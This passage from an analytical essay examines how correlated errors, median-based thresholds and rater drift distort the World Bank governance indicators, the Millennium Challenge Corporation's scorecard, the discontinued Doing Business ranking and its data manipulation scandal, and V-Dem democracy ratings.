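When ρ is 0.5, increasing the number of sources from nine to 35 barely reduces the standard error, and no number of sources could bring it below 0.71σ. The World Bank's formula for the standard error omits ρ. If errors are positively correlated, the published margins of error are too narrow.

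Shared errors can also give less accurate sources more weight. Suppose that true governance has a variance of 1 across countries. Two expert sources each have an error variance of 0.5, of which 0.4 is common to both because their experts read the same reports. A third source is more accurate, with independent errors and an error variance of 0.3. A statistician who fits the model assuming all errors are independent will estimate an error variance of about 0.07 for each of the first two sources and 0.82 for the third. The first two then get about 46% of the weight each, and the third gets 4%. The real effect is probably much milder, since the World Bank's scores change little when the sources are weighted equally.

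The World Bank excludes expert assessments that explicitly draw on existing data sources, as well as the Corruption Perceptions Index, because it is itself a compilation. These rules prevent formal copying, but an expert may still remember a published score. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the judgements in different expert assessments may overlap.

Some of the more heavily weighted sources already influenced aid decisions before the World Bank put them into its indicators. The African Development Bank and the World Bank itself rate countries' policies and institutions partly to decide how to distribute grants and cheap loans. A donor that relies on Control of Corruption may therefore be repeating another donor's judgement while believing it has consulted an independent source.

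The World Bank's corruption score agrees closely with Transparency International's, but this does little to show whether either is accurate. Fazekas and Ferrali (2023), in *Advances in measuring corruption and agenda for the future*, put the correlation at 0.98 but call it only a weak test because the two measures are so similar. Pinková and Jusko (2021), in *Experts and Questions*, compared the sources behind the 2018 scores for Central Europe. Transparency International used 10 sources and the World Bank used 14, with 9 in common.

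Experts can also make the same mistake because they follow the same news. Indonesia's score in the Corruption Perceptions Index, then on a scale from 0 to 10, fell from 2.0 in 1998 to 1.7 in 1999, after President Suharto lost power. Fazekas and Ferrali cite Olken and Pande's argument that bribery had not increased, but that a freer press was reporting more of it. If they are right, experts marked Indonesia down because its press had become freer, which would normally help to control corruption.

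Some evidence supports the experts' ratings. Fazekas and Ferrali report that Lambsdorff, the designer of the Corruption Perceptions Index, found high correlations between Western and non-Western experts' ratings in 2005. This makes a purely Western bias less likely, although both groups could have taken the same mistake from the same newspapers. Fazekas and Ferrali also cite a study of candidates for office in Uttar Pradesh, India, in which expert opinion correlated at 0.75 with a more direct measure of corruption. Experts evidently can know who is corrupt when the question is specific and local. The survey of eight African cities in the previous section is closer to how donors use the scores, and there the experts' estimates followed the World Bank's score but not what households reported.

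### Does recent growth colour the ratings?

A booming economy could also mislead many raters at once. In 2007 two American social scientists, Marcus Kurtz and Andrew Schrank, argued that raters judge a government more favourably when its economy has recently grown. Pinková and Jusko list them among the critics who consider such indicators misleading. Kaufmann, Kraay and Massimo Mastruzzi, who produced the World Bank's indicators at the time, rejected the criticism. The dispute matters because economists have used governance scores to argue that good government causes growth, and if growth itself raises the scores, some of that evidence is circular.

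Suppose a country's ratings rise after five years of strong growth. It is hard to tell why from growth figures and ratings alone. Raters may have credited the government with a commodity boom it didn't cause. Or the government may have really improved governance by spending tax revenue from the boom on auditors and better-paid judges. Or an earlier reform may have caused the growth, and the raters may have noticed the reform late. In all three cases, past growth would be correlated with present ratings.

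A partial test is whether ratings help predict future growth after accounting for past growth. If raters merely reward past growth, the ratings should add little to the forecast. But they might also add little if good government raises incomes slowly, over decades, because a five-year forecast could miss most of the effect. A better test would use evidence that a boom is unlikely to distort, such as audits or firms' reports of the bribes they paid. If ratings improved after growth while bribes and missing money stayed the same, the critics would have a strong case.

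In the formula, a bias from growth can raise ρ above zero. If it accounted for a quarter of every source's error variance, ρ would be 0.25, and the standard error with nine sources would be 0.58σ instead of 0.33σ. Kaufmann and Kraay, who built the indicators, returned to correlated errors in their 2024 paper, so they also thought the problem deserved further analysis.

### The corruption hurdle

President George W. Bush announced the idea for the MCC in 2002. He wanted objective criteria to determine which countries received its money, so the agency has published annual scorecards of outside indicators. The Center for Global Development, a Washington research organisation, says in its commentary *A Quick Look at MCC's New Scorecards* that a country historically had to pass at least half of all the indicators, at least one of two indicators on political rights and civil liberties, and Control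 of Corruption. The agency called the last a "hard hurdle" because no other indicator could substitute for it.

To pass, a country had to score in the top half of its income group. The MCC compares countries with similar incomes because richer countries tend to score better. But because the passing mark is the median, about half the group must fail, however much its members improve. A government can reduce corruption and still fail because others in its group improved more, or pass because they got worse. The World Bank's new absolute scale doesn't change this, since the MCC still compares each country's corruption score with the median.

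A hurdle turns a small difference in scores into a pass or a fail. Suppose a country scores 0.05 above the median, or one third of its standard error of 0.15. If the errors are normally distributed and the median is known exactly, the probability that the country's true level is above the median is about 63%. To be 95% sure, the agency would need a margin of about 0.25.

Shared errors reduce this probability further. If the standard error of 0.15 was calculated from nine equally good sources by assuming their errors were independent, but ρ was really 0.5, the correct standard error would be about 0.34. The chance that the country was truly above the median would then fall to about 56%.

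Jiang and colleagues' results show that the indicators are coarse for this purpose. Using 90% confidence intervals, they could distinguish just over 60% of all pairs of countries in 2024. Pairs within an income group are harder to tell apart because their scores are closer. From 2004 to 2024, only about 7% of economies in a typical dimension showed a statistically clear improvement, and about 6% showed a statistically clear decline. Many of the countries that crossed a median from one year to the next must therefore have done so without any change that the data could establish.

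The MCC's threshold resembles the funding threshold in the first section, where an early error decided which of two identical countries got money and a better future, but it is less strict. The board has always been free to consider other information, and a country that passes may still get nothing. The grants also often pay for projects such as electricity supply, which may do little to improve a corruption rating. But the Center for Global Development reports that the vast majority of the countries the board has chosen had passed the scorecard that year, so a country with a failing score has usually not been chosen.

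### Whether governments reformed to pass

Supporters of the agency use the term "MCC effect" for reforms that governments undertake in the hope of qualifying. The most detailed example comes from *The ‘MCC Effect’ is real. The Trump administration must not overlook it*, an Atlantic Council article by a former US ambassador to Côte d'Ivoire. The country was far from passing when Alassane Ouattara became president in 2011. He made passing a priority, and the country qualified within a few years. It then secured a compact, the agency's main type of grant, that eventually exceeded $536 million.

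The ambassador served there from 2019 to 2023 and dealt with the ministers responsible, so his account is good evidence that the government cared about the scorecard. It is weaker evidence that the scorecard caused the reforms, partly because he was defending the agency while its future was in doubt. Ouattara, an economist and former senior official of the International Monetary Fund, wanted to attract investors anyway. He also took over after a violent conflict, and many ratings would probably have recovered under any stable government. The economy also grew enough to move the country into a higher income group, so if growth does affect ratings, it may explain part of the improvement.

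When Côte d'Ivoire moved to a higher income group, it faced a higher standard and failed the hurdle in its first year there, although the ambassador describes no decline in how it was governed. The MCC kept working with the country, and it soon passed again.

A stronger test would compare candidate countries with similar ones whose incomes were just too high to qualify, before and after the agency was created. If only the candidates improved on the scored indicators, the incentive would be the likely reason. In December 2024 Congress added some upper-middle-income countries to the candidate pool, which could give researchers a new group to study. But the agency changed its scorecard within a year, so the effects of joining the pool and of the new rules will be hard to separate.

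Even a clear improvement in scores would not show whether governments had reduced corruption or only the perception of it. Jiang and colleagues argue that perceptions are harder to game than legal indicators, since a government can't improve them just by passing a law that appears on a checklist. That seems right, but the Indonesian case suggests that if press reports of bribery lower a country's score, its government can gain by keeping them out of the newspapers. The scorecard's requirements on civil liberties partly counter this incentive. The ambassador told Ivorian ministers that "perceptions matter, whether you agree with them or not". This was sound advice for passing the scorecard, but it could encourage a government either to reduce corruption or only to make it less visible.

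In Liberia the scorecard has become part of party politics, much as Kelley and Simmons's account of public comparison would predict. An opinion article, AllAfrica's *Liberia's MCC Scorecards Tell a Harder Story Than the Politics*, compares the last scorecard under President George Weah, on which Liberia passed 14 of 20 indicators, with two under his successor, Joseph Boakai, on which it passed 11 of 20 and then 12 of 22. The article notes that the change from 20 to 22 indicators makes the last comparison imperfect.

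### The agency's rules and status in 2026

That change was part of the largest revision of the scorecard in years. Under MCC's *Selection Criteria and Methodology Report for Fiscal Year 2026* (2025), a country must pass at least 11 of 22 indicators, a new Personal Freedom indicator, and either Control of Corruption or a new Government Accountability indicator. A country can therefore qualify with a corruption score below the median. If it passes only one of the corruption and accountability indicators, the board examines why and consults the US embassy and other experts.

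There was a reasonable case for ending the stand-alone hurdle. Development experts had long objected to relying so heavily on imprecise perception data, and a 63% chance of being on the right side of a line is a poor basis for refusing a grant. But the replacement also relies on outside judgements. The Center for Global Development reports that Government Accountability combines a bribery risk index from TRACE with the political part of the Bertelsmann Transformation Index. The Bertelsmann index is one of the World Bank's 35 sources, so the replacement is not entirely independent of the World Bank's data. Personal Freedom draws on Voice and Accountability, the dimension from which the World Bank removed many of the 27 political indicators.

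The new indicators also have fixed pass marks for all income levels, which makes them easier for richer candidates to pass. The Center for Global Development found a substantial rise in the pass rate among countries with incomes per person between $4,496 and $7,855. On 17 December 2025 the MCC's board selected Ecuador, which is in that group, to develop a compact.

Since 2025, the board has considered opportunities to advance "America First" priorities alongside governance scores, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Millennium Challenge Corporation*. The selection report lists supply chains and openings for US businesses among the relevant information. A government that wants a compact may therefore have less reason to focus on its corruption rating.

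For a time it was unclear whether countries would have any new compacts to compete for. In May 2025, MCC requested $224 million in its *Fiscal Year 2026 Congressional Budget Justification* (2025), down from $930 million, with nothing for compacts. A year later, it requested $609 million in its *Fiscal Year 2027 Congressional Budget Justification* (2026), while proposing to cancel $385 million in unspent balances from earlier years. The agency is still operating, and its *Millennium Challenge Corporation Candidate Country Report for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), published on 31 August 2026, lists 91 candidate countries and sets the income ceiling at $8,105 per person.

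The World Bank also sought technical comments on its proposed revision of the indicators from its own departments and from the MCC, a major user of the scores. It scheduled the first revised scores for 15 December 2025, after the MCC had issued its scorecards for fiscal year 2026. The scorecards for fiscal year 2027 should therefore be the first to reflect the new method, and some countries near a median may cross it solely because of the recalculation.

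## Doing Business: a ranking that governments set out to climb

The Millennium Challenge Corporation also used parts of Doing Business, the World Bank's annual report on business regulation, to choose which countries to fund. Unlike the Worldwide Governance Indicators, Doing Business mostly measured rules that a government could change, such as how many days it took to register a company. A minister who wanted a better rank could look up which rules to change, and many did. The Bank published 17 editions and closed the report in September 2021, after reviews found that its staff had improperly altered the data for four countries.

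### One imaginary firm in 190 countries

*The Development Effectiveness of the Use of Doing Business Indicators*, by the World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group, describes how staff collected the data. They wrote a standard scenario for each area of regulation, such as building a warehouse of a given kind. Lawyers, accountants, freight forwarders and other intermediaries then told them what the rules required in that scenario. Each scenario was set in the country's largest business city or, from 2015, in the two largest if the country had more than 100 million people. This made countries easier to compare and cost much less than surveying firms everywhere. But the scenarios didn't all describe the same firm. The company in the start-up scenario could not trade abroad, for example, so it would never have gone through the customs procedures that another part of the index measured.

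The 2004 edition covered 133 countries and five areas of regulation. The 2020 edition covered 190 countries and 12 areas, 10 of which counted towards the overall score. Measures of time, cost, procedures and documents, where lower is better, made up 62.5% of that score. Another 25.6% depended on whether a particular law or institution existed, and only 11.9% on results observed in practice.

The index therefore measured the burden of regulation on a firm, but not the benefits to anyone else. Trade unions and the International Labour Organization objected that the index ignored the consequences for workers, and the Bank eventually removed the labour indicators.

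The Bank put data on 110 countries online in 2002 without ranking them. It added lists of the best and worst performers in 2005 and ranked every country from 2006. *The Power of Ranking* (Doshi, Kelley and Simmons, 2019), the study of this index in Kelley and Simmons's symposium, quotes a 2005 staff paper on the reason for the ranks. Politicians, journalists and development experts could easily understand a single rank, the staff wrote, and this created pressure to reform. They compared it to sport: "once you start keeping score everyone wants to win." The staff paper's first author was Simeon Djankov, an economist who had helped to found Doing Business and later played a large part in its end.

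### Officials who promised a rank

King Abdullah of Saudi Arabia said in 2006 that he wanted his country in the ranking's top ten by 2010. In 2012, Vladimir Putin ordered his government to raise Russia from 120th place to 50th by 2015 and 20th by 2018. Indonesia's president aimed to move the country from 109th to 40th. These goals were for a country's rank, not for its level of investment or number of new firms.

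Doshi and colleagues measured the index's media attention by searching a database of more than 50,000 online media sources for Doing Business and seven competing indices. Between 2010 and 2017, Doing Business had 28,798 mentions, or 65% of the total, and the next most mentioned index had 7,263. They also read 51 English-language news stories from 2016 in which senior officials from 26 countries discussed the ranking. About 60% of the officials were heads of state, ministers or deputy ministers. In half the countries, officials publicly committed to a specific target rank. The stories show that some of the people who took the ranking seriously had the power to change laws, but the researchers chose stories in which officials mentioned the index, so the sample can't show how often governments ignored it.

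By 2015, more than 50 countries had also set up government committees that used the Doing Business indicators to plan reforms. Between 2007 and 2014, countries with such committees made an average of 2.7 reforms a year and rose 11 places, while countries without them made 1.2 reforms a year and fell 13 places. Each reform raised a country's rank the following year by about 1.03 places if it had a committee and 0.55 if it did not. Doshi and colleagues controlled for the previous rank and the year, and concluded that the committees helped governments choose reforms strategically.

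This is plausible, but a government that sets up a committee is probably already keener on reform. The researchers also had no dates for when the committees began, so some may have started after much of the rise in the rankings. A committee might also gain more places per reform by making sure that ministries carry reforms out, which has little to do with strategy.

### Reforms before and after the ranking

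It is harder to tell whether the ranking itself caused reforms that the data alone would not have caused. Doshi and colleagues looked for a break in 2006, when the full ranking first appeared, in four measures from the start-up section: the number of procedures, the days they took, their cost, and the minimum capital a founder had to pay in. The data covered 134 countries, and the model controlled for each country's income, growth, political regime, loans from the Bank and previous value on the measure.

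All four measures fell faster after 2006, but they were already falling before then. When the researchers allowed for a steady downward trend, only two still showed a change after 2006. Costs were about 5% lower after the ranking began than the model would otherwise predict, and the number of procedures was about 2% lower. Both estimates are significant at the 10% level but not at the usual 5%. Each year's value in the model also depends on the previous year's, so small yearly effects add up. If the estimates are right, the eventual reductions would be roughly 15% in cost and 9% in procedures.

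The test could miss a real effect, because the Bank introduced its monitoring gradually and governments need time to change laws, so the effect might not appear as a sudden change in 2006. It could also suggest an effect that didn't exist, because the Bank began ranking every country in the same year, which left no unranked group for comparison. Any worldwide change after 2006, such as the spread of online registration, could look like an effect of the ranking.

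### What a low rank does to an investor

Governments often said that a better rank would attract investment. Economists had found that countries with better ranks receive more foreign investment, but investors may be responding to the underlying business conditions. To isolate the effect of the rank, Doshi and colleagues ran an experiment with 150 investment professionals in the United States who had more than five years in the industry.

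All participants in the experiment read the same four facts about an unnamed emerging economy: growth of 7%, inflation of 6%, unemployment of 10% and income per person of $6,000. One group also read that the country ranked 30th for ease of doing business, another read that it ranked 130th, and a control group read nothing about its rank. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how likely they were to recommend investing in the country. All the figures came from India, which had ranked 130th and was aiming for 30th.

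Investors who saw a rank of 30 gave ratings 1.13 points higher than those who saw 130. The control group, which saw no rank, gave ratings 0.98 points higher than the group that saw 130 and 0.15 points lower than the group that saw 30, and the second difference is indistinguishable from zero. So most of the effect came from the poor rank putting investors off. When the researchers controlled for participants' industry, experience and other characteristics, the gap between the control group and the group that saw 130 shrank to 0.59 points and was significant only at the 10% level. The gap between the groups that saw 30 and 130 hardly changed.

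The experiment is evidence for only the first step of the resource effect, in which a score changes investors' opinions. The participants were not investing money, and they had only four other facts to consider. An investor who has spent months studying a country would probably give its rank much less weight. Still, the experiment suggests that ministers had some reason to fear a low rank.

### India's campaign

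Doshi and colleagues follow India's government more closely than any other, using sources independent of the Bank. During his election campaign, Narendra Modi criticised the governing party over India's low rank. After he became prime minister in 2014, he set a target of 50th place and later of 30th. About a month after he announced the effort to raise India's rank, the department in charge published 46 proposals that matched the Bank's sub-indicators almost exactly. The government put licence applications online, simplified import and export documents, and cut the time to register a business from 27 days to one.

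India's government also created its own version of the ranking for the country's states, scoring them on a 98-point plan with the Bank's help and publishing the results. Modi's party led seven of the top ten states in one edition. Before an election in Bihar, Modi's finance minister told voters that Bihar ranked 21st while Gujarat, which Modi used to govern, ranked first. When India rose 30 places to 100th in the 2018 edition of Doing Business, Modi gave a speech to celebrate, and the Bank's chief executive attended. His opponent Rahul Gandhi replied that the government should ask Indians whether doing business had become any easier.

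Doshi and colleagues accept that Modi would have been a reformer without the ranking. But the ranking influenced which reforms he chose, so it matters whether the Bank had picked the right things to measure. Indian officials also sought a better rank by lobbying the Bank's Doing Business team directly.

### Rules on paper and waits in practice

*How Business Is Done in the Developing World* (Hallward-Driemeier and Pritchett, 2015) examines what happens when regulations are strict but the government is unwilling or unable to enforce them. Doing Business recorded the time and cost that the law required, while the World Bank's Enterprise Surveys asked firms how long they had actually waited. An earlier version of the study found that the legal times and the reported waits were largely unrelated. In some countries that ranked poorly for construction permits, firms got their permits faster than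 firms in countries that ranked well.

One explanation is that firms often bargain with officials instead of following the rules. Suppose the law requires 200 days for a permit, but a firm with a friend in the ministry waits 30 days and a firm without one waits 300. If the government cuts the legal time to 100 days, its score improves, but both firms may wait as long as before. *Deals versus Rules* (Hallward-Driemeier, Khun-Jush and Pritchett, 2010) found that the official measures were "virtually uncorrelated" with what firms in Africa reported. It also found that firms that avoided the official costs still paid to do so, and that the gap between rules and practice was larger where the formal burden was heavier.

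The World Bank's own Independent Evaluation Group reached a similar result. It found a correlation of 0.23 between the official time for a construction permit and the time firms reported. For an electricity connection the correlation was 0.10, so the official figure accounted for about 1% of the variation in firms' answers. The correlations were higher for exporting (0.35) and importing (0.42). The official times for permits and electricity connections tended to be too long, which is consistent with many firms finding a way round the rules.

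The overall score did better, with a correlation of 0.77 with a World Economic Forum survey that asked managers how burdensome they found their government's requirements. As with the corruption indices, agreement across the whole world is a fairly easy test. A government trying to climb the ranking needed its score to follow changes in the burden on its firms, and the correlation doesn't establish that it would.

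The evaluators also studied ten countries in detail. Several rose far in the ranking between the 2010 and 2020 editions without a clear economic result.

| Country | Rank, 2010 edition | Rank, 2020 edition | What the evaluators found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morocco | 128 | 53 | Economic growth and job growth slowed |
| India | 133 | 63 | Business groups and foreign investors said they did not feel the benefit |
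| China | 89 | 31 | Analysts could not capture an economic effect |
| Russia | 120 | 28 | Some constraints that firms reported in surveys got worse |
| Rwanda | 67 | 38 | Income per person did not grow as planned |
| Jordan | 100 | 75 | Direct economic benefits were hard to identify |

Rwanda rose to fourth in the world for access to credit, yet only 12% of its firms reported using bank finance for investment. Another government thoroughly streamlined construction permits, but businesses said they still had to meet an official at the end of the process who expected a bribe.

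These comparisons have no control group, as the World Bank Independent Evaluation Group acknowledges, so Morocco might have grown even more slowly without its reforms. The evaluators also tried regressions but decided not to rely on them because small changes to the model changed the results. The wider research is more favourable. Several studies link lower entry costs to the creation or growth of firms, and 85% of the rigorous articles that the evaluators found associated reforms of this kind with some benefit. But the Doing Business reports went much further, repeatedly linking reform to jobs and economic growth, and only 13% of the articles the reports cited used methods that met the evaluators' standard.

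Whether governments were gaming the index depends on what it was meant to measure. Doshi and colleagues looked for gaming in several ways and found no systematic evidence of it. A government that shortened a legal procedure deserved a better score for its formal rules, but the change did not necessarily make it easier to do business, which the index was named for. The Bank often gave credit when a government issued a law, before anyone had implemented it, so a minister could improve a country's ranking without cheating and without helping many firms.

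Some of the effort did go to things the index left out. Morocco's committee later took on reforms that did not improve its ranking, and Colombia checked the Doing Business data against other sources before choosing its priorities. But in Afghanistan, the agenda never went beyond the indicators.

### When the method moves the rank

A country's rank could also change because Bank staff revised the indicators. In January 2018 Paul Romer, then the Bank's chief economist, publicly questioned Chile's fall in the ranking under a left-wing president. He said that changes in method had caused the fall and looked politically motivated. He soon added that he had seen no signs of manipulation, and he left the Bank the same month. Kar, Pritchett and colleagues, in *Doing business in a deals world*, report that the controversy led the Bank to commission an external audit of Chile's ranking.

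The same question arose about India's 30-place jump. Justin Sandefur and Divyanshi Wadhwa of the Center for Global Development argued in 2018 that a change of method explained the rise better than reform did. The new method may well have been better, but ranks from before and after the change were not comparable. The Bank recalculated some earlier figures for researchers, but politicians had made their promises about the published rank, and few voters would have known that the Bank's changes of method caused part of a rise or fall.

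### China stays at 78

The Bank was under pressure too. The main account is *Investigation of Data Irregularities in Doing Business 2018 and Doing Business 2020* (Machen, Jones and colleagues, 2021), a report by WilmerHale, a law firm the Bank had hired. The lawyers reviewed 80,000 documents and interviewed more than three dozen current and former employees. They did not check the accuracy of the data, because earlier reviews by the Bank had established that staff had made improper changes.

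In 2017 the Bank was asking its member governments for more capital, and it expected China to play a key role. China had ranked 78th in the previous edition, and its officials had complained repeatedly that the rank did not reflect their reforms. In October, staff calculated that China would fall to 85th in the 2018 edition. A senior director explained that China had improved in absolute terms but that countries ranked near it had improved more.

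On 16 October a manager approved the report for printing with China ranked 85th. The next day, aides to the Bank's president, Jim Yong Kim, met the team to discuss how to raise China's rank and asked for a simulation that added Hong Kong's data to China's, which would have put China 70th. Kristalina Georgieva, then the Bank's chief executive, took over the matter on 18 October and ruled out adding Hong Kong for political reasons. A manager then suggested using the better of Beijing's and Shanghai's results instead of their weighted average, but the same rule would have helped other large countries.

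Finally Djankov, by then an adviser to Georgieva, worked with the team's managers to find individual answers that were open to reasonable question and that they could change without affecting other countries. One concerned a Chinese law on secured loans, about which experts disagreed. Three such changes raised China's score by less than a point, which lifted it seven places, back to 78. Scores in the middle of the table were so close that a few defensible judgements could decide whether a government saw its result as a success or a failure.

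Machen and his colleagues concluded that Kim's aides had applied direct and indirect pressure, presumably on his instructions, and that Georgieva and Djankov had pressed for specific changes to the data. They found no proof that Kim had ordered improper changes, and he told them that his staff might have misread his wish to be informed. Georgieva denied asking Djankov to get involved, and Djankov denied any role. Machen's team did not believe them, citing e-mails and records of who had entered the building. Georgieva, who by then headed the International Monetary Fund, publicly rejected the findings. The Fund's board reviewed the case in October 2021, decided that the evidence did not conclusively show that she had played an improper role, and kept her in the job. Staff changed the numbers, and the reasons the rank mattered to the Bank are well established, but who asked for the changes is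 still disputed.

### Saudi Arabia and Azerbaijan

In the 2020 edition, the alterations concerned a list of the countries that had improved most. A draft put Jordan first and Saudi Arabia second. A manager said that Djankov, who now supervised the report, told the team to find a way to move Jordan down because a country under such economic and social strain would not be a credible winner. An employee went to Jordan to check its reforms and found that the data were correct. The team then raised Saudi Arabia's score by adding a point for its treatment of debts and reducing the recorded time for complying with value added tax. The United Arab Emirates had a similar tax, so the team changed its data too, but this did not affect its rank.

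Azerbaijan lost nearly two points and its place on the list because Djankov refused to count three of its reforms. He also brought forward a change in how the index measured the protection of minority investors after hearing that it would lower Azerbaijan's score. The change affected many other countries too. Djankov said that the Azerbaijani government had improperly influenced the local experts who supplied the data, and that his decision was correct. He had some reason for his suspicion, since the experts lived and worked under the government they were helping to rate. But the team had checked the data and confirmed most of the reforms, and there was no written rule for settling such disputes. Employees told the lawyers that they were afraid to object. Some were on short contracts and could have lost the right to stay in the United States.

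The Bank also sold advice to governments, including Saudi Arabia's, that wanted to improve their business regulation. Most of the employees the lawyers interviewed saw this as a conflict of interest. A better rank for a client would show that the advice had worked. The World Bank Independent Evaluation Group estimates that governments paid for only about $20 million of advisory projects informed by Doing Business in fiscal years 2010 to 2020, compared with $14.9 billion in lending informed by it. Governments also own and fund the Bank, which was probably a much stronger reason to please them. The case goes beyond the publisher effect, because managers introduced new errors into an index whose influence had made governments care about it.

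### The closure and the successor

Employees reported the irregularities internally in June 2020, after Djankov had left. According to the World Bank, management then paused the next edition, began a series of reviews and audits, and later published corrected data. The World Bank's Independent Evaluation Group had drafted recommendations for using the indicators more carefully, including a proposal that the Bank stop treating them as targets in its own projects. The group was still revising its text in September 2021 when management discontinued Doing Business.

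In February 2022 the Bank published a first outline of a replacement, later named Business Ready, or B-READY. The first edition, published in October 2024, covered 50 economies, with more to follow in later editions. B-READY addresses several of the criticisms of Doing Business. It combines experts' answers about the rules with surveys of firms, so it can compare what the law requires with what happens in practice. It also scores the public services that help firms comply, and in the first edition countries generally did worse on these than on their regulations. It doesn't combine its scores into one overall rank.

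That last change removes the overall rank that presidents used to promise to reach. It should make lobbying for a particular position less attractive, although journalists can still sort countries by any of the separate scores. It may also reduce the Bank's influence. If its staff were right in 2005 that the single rank created the pressure to reform, a government that does badly in B-READY will find it easier to ignore the result.

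## Democracy ratings: a decline in democracy or stricter raters

World Bank managers altered Doing Business data deliberately, but experts can also lower a country's score unintentionally if they judge the same conduct more harshly than they did ten years earlier. Average ratings of democracy have fallen since the early 2010s, and political scientists disagree about how much of the fall is real. The same doubt applies to any panels that score the same subjects repeatedly, including those that grade AI companies.

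Much of the dispute concerns Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a project based at the University of Gothenburg. It draws on more than 4,200 country experts, according to Pemstein, Marquardt and colleagues (2026), in *The V–Dem Measurement Model*. In 2023 V-Dem's researchers reported that democracy for the average person in the world was back at its 1986 level. They called their 2026 report *Unraveling The Democratic Era?*

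### How V-Dem turns answers into scores

V-Dem's Electoral Democracy Index runs from 0 to 1 and has five parts. Two of them, the share of citizens with the vote and whether officials are elected, are largely matters of fact. The other three, freedom of association, freedom of expression and clean elections, depend on experts' answers to specific questions. For example, experts judge whether an election was free and fair on a scale from 0 to 4. Usually five to ten experts, whom V-Dem calls coders, answer each question for a given country and year. Their answers typically have a standard deviation of 20% to 25% of the scale.

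V-Dem's statisticians assume that every country has a true level on each question, which coders perceive with some error. A coder chooses the next higher answer when the perceived level passes a threshold, and thresholds differ between coders. Suppose an election's true quality is 0.6 and two coders both perceive it correctly. The lenient coder answers 3 for anything above 0.5, while the strict coder requires 0.7 for a 3 and so answers 2. The model estimates each coder's thresholds and reliability together with the countries' true levels, and gives unreliable coders less weight.

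If every coder rated only one country, V-Dem's model could not distinguish a country with strict coders from one with bad elections. V-Dem therefore asks some coders to rate other countries as well. It also asks coders to rate vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary cases. Everyone reads the same description, so a lower rating indicates a stricter coder. V-Dem's *Methodology* describes how the model uses both sets of ratings to estimate how differently coders use the scale.

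This puts coders on a common scale, but the model assumes that each coder's thresholds stay the same over time. Suppose the lenient coder starts to require 0.7 for a 3, and the other coders raise their thresholds too. The next election, again at 0.6, now gets a 2, and the model records a decline. Knutsen, Marquardt and colleagues, who include the director of the V-Dem Institute, defend V-Dem's ratings in *Conceptual and Measurement Issues in Assessing Democratic Backsliding* (2024), but acknowledge that the model probably could not correct for a shift that all of a country's experts made at the same time. As with the sources behind the World Bank's governance indicators, a lone coder who kept to the old standard could also get less weight for disagreeing with the rest.

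Freedom House, an American organisation that also rates countries every year, has 150 to 170 analysts and advisers (Gorokhovskaia, 2024, *Difficult to Count, Important to Measure*). Its analysts meet and agree on each score. Discussion can correct one analyst's unusual strictness, but it leaves no separate ratings that statisticians could use to estimate that strictness. Most of the tests use V-Dem's data because V-Dem publishes its coders' individual answers.

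### What stricter raters do to ranks and trends

The change in a country's score is the sum of two parts:

change in score = change in democracy + change in the raters' standards

Ratings show only the combined effect of changes in democracy and changes in how strict the raters are, so a researcher needs other information to separate the two. Suppose three countries score 80, 60 and 55 out of 100, and none of them becomes more or less democratic over the next ten years.

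| Country | Original score | Later score if all raters become 5 points stricter | Later score if only B's raters become 10 points stricter |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 75 | 80 |
| B | 60 | 55 | 50 |
| C | 55 | 50 | 55 |
| Average | 65 | 60 | 61.7 |

When all raters become stricter by the same amount, the order of the countries and the gaps between them stay the same, but the average falls even though democracy has not declined. A donor that compared each country with the median would make the same choices as before, but one with a fixed pass mark of 55 would now reject C. When only B's raters become stricter, B drops below C, so both the ranking and the trend are wrong.

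Raters could plausibly have become stricter about only certain countries, because the press follows some countries much more closely than others. *Resilience of Democracy's Third Wave* questions V-Dem's declining scores for Ukraine around the time Russia invaded Crimea. At the time, Ukraine had relatively free elections and pluralistic media, and its government had not arrested opposition leaders.

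### Incumbents still lose elections

Little and Meng, in *Measuring Democratic Backsliding* (2024), looked for evidence of a decline in facts that require little judgement. They reasoned that leaders ban opposition parties, control the media and appoint loyal election officials mainly to stay in power, so if more leaders were succeeding, ruling parties should be losing fewer elections. But the rate at which they lose has shown no clear trend since about 2000, and winners' shares of votes and seats have, if anything, fallen.

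Little and Meng also examined term limits, which leaders reached 234 times between 2000 and 2018. Leaders made a serious attempt to stay on in 60 of these cases and succeeded in 34, again with no clear trend. Governments have jailed more journalists since about 2000, but murders of journalists have fallen since about 2008. The average of 12 of Little and Meng's measures, which leaves out attacks on journalists, generally kept rising after 2000, while the V-Dem and Freedom House averages fell modestly.

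The expert ratings themselves show only a small decline when every country counts equally. V-Dem's comparison with 1986 weights countries by population, so India and China have a large influence on it. With the same weighting, Little and Meng's index also falls from about 2018, but it doesn't fall without those two countries.

Little and Meng offer two explanations for the gap between the facts and the ratings. First, experts may have become harsher, or may see more bad news about the same amount of misconduct. In one dataset, reported events of democratic erosion per affected country more than doubled between 2000 and 2018. Second, leaders may have switched to subtler methods that election statistics miss. Little and Meng doubt this explains the whole gap, because leaders who had become better at manipulation should be winning more often.

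That argument depends on governments being as popular as before. Suppose ruling parties would once have lost 30% of fair elections but would now lose 45%. If they still lose only 30%, manipulation is keeping many of them in power even though the loss rate hasn't changed. Little and Meng mention this possibility and say they know of no evidence for it. They claim only that the evidence for a large global decline is too weak. In *What We Do and Do Not Know about Democratic Backsliding* (2024), their answer to critics, they agree that democracy is eroding in at least some countries.

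### What the election statistics miss

Knutsen and colleagues object that most of these measures are too easy to satisfy. One of them, a seven-point scale of legislative competition, gives the top score to a country whose largest party holds less than 75% of the seats. A government could censor the press and take control of the courts without lowering its score on this scale. Little and Meng's combined index gives China a perfect score from 1982 to 2017, including 1989, the year of the Tiananmen Square massacre. Data for China existed for only four of the 12 measures, and the country's formal rules satisfied all four. The index also gives Turkey its highest score in 1980, the year of a military coup.

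Little and Meng intended the index to summarise world trends, not to score individual countries. This reasonably answers part of the objection, because a score that is always too high by the same amount does not distort a trend. But a measure on which most countries already have full marks can stay flat while democracy gets worse. China's score fell from 1.00 to 0.75 in 2018, when it abolished presidential term limits, and this drop probably explains some of the fall in the population-weighted index that year.

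Knutsen and colleagues also found that countries with missing data tended to be those declining on V-Dem's index, so the averages may leave out some of the worst cases. But this check relies on V-Dem's ratings, so it would give a similar result if experts had rated those countries too harshly. Even the factual measures require some judgement. In the election dataset that Little and Meng used, two coders working on the same case agreed 83% of the time on average, and only 58% on one item.

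The election data are therefore evidence against a worldwide return to banned parties and cancelled elections. They can't rule out a decline in press freedom or judicial independence, and V-Dem's questions on freedom of expression and censorship are among those that most often show a decline.

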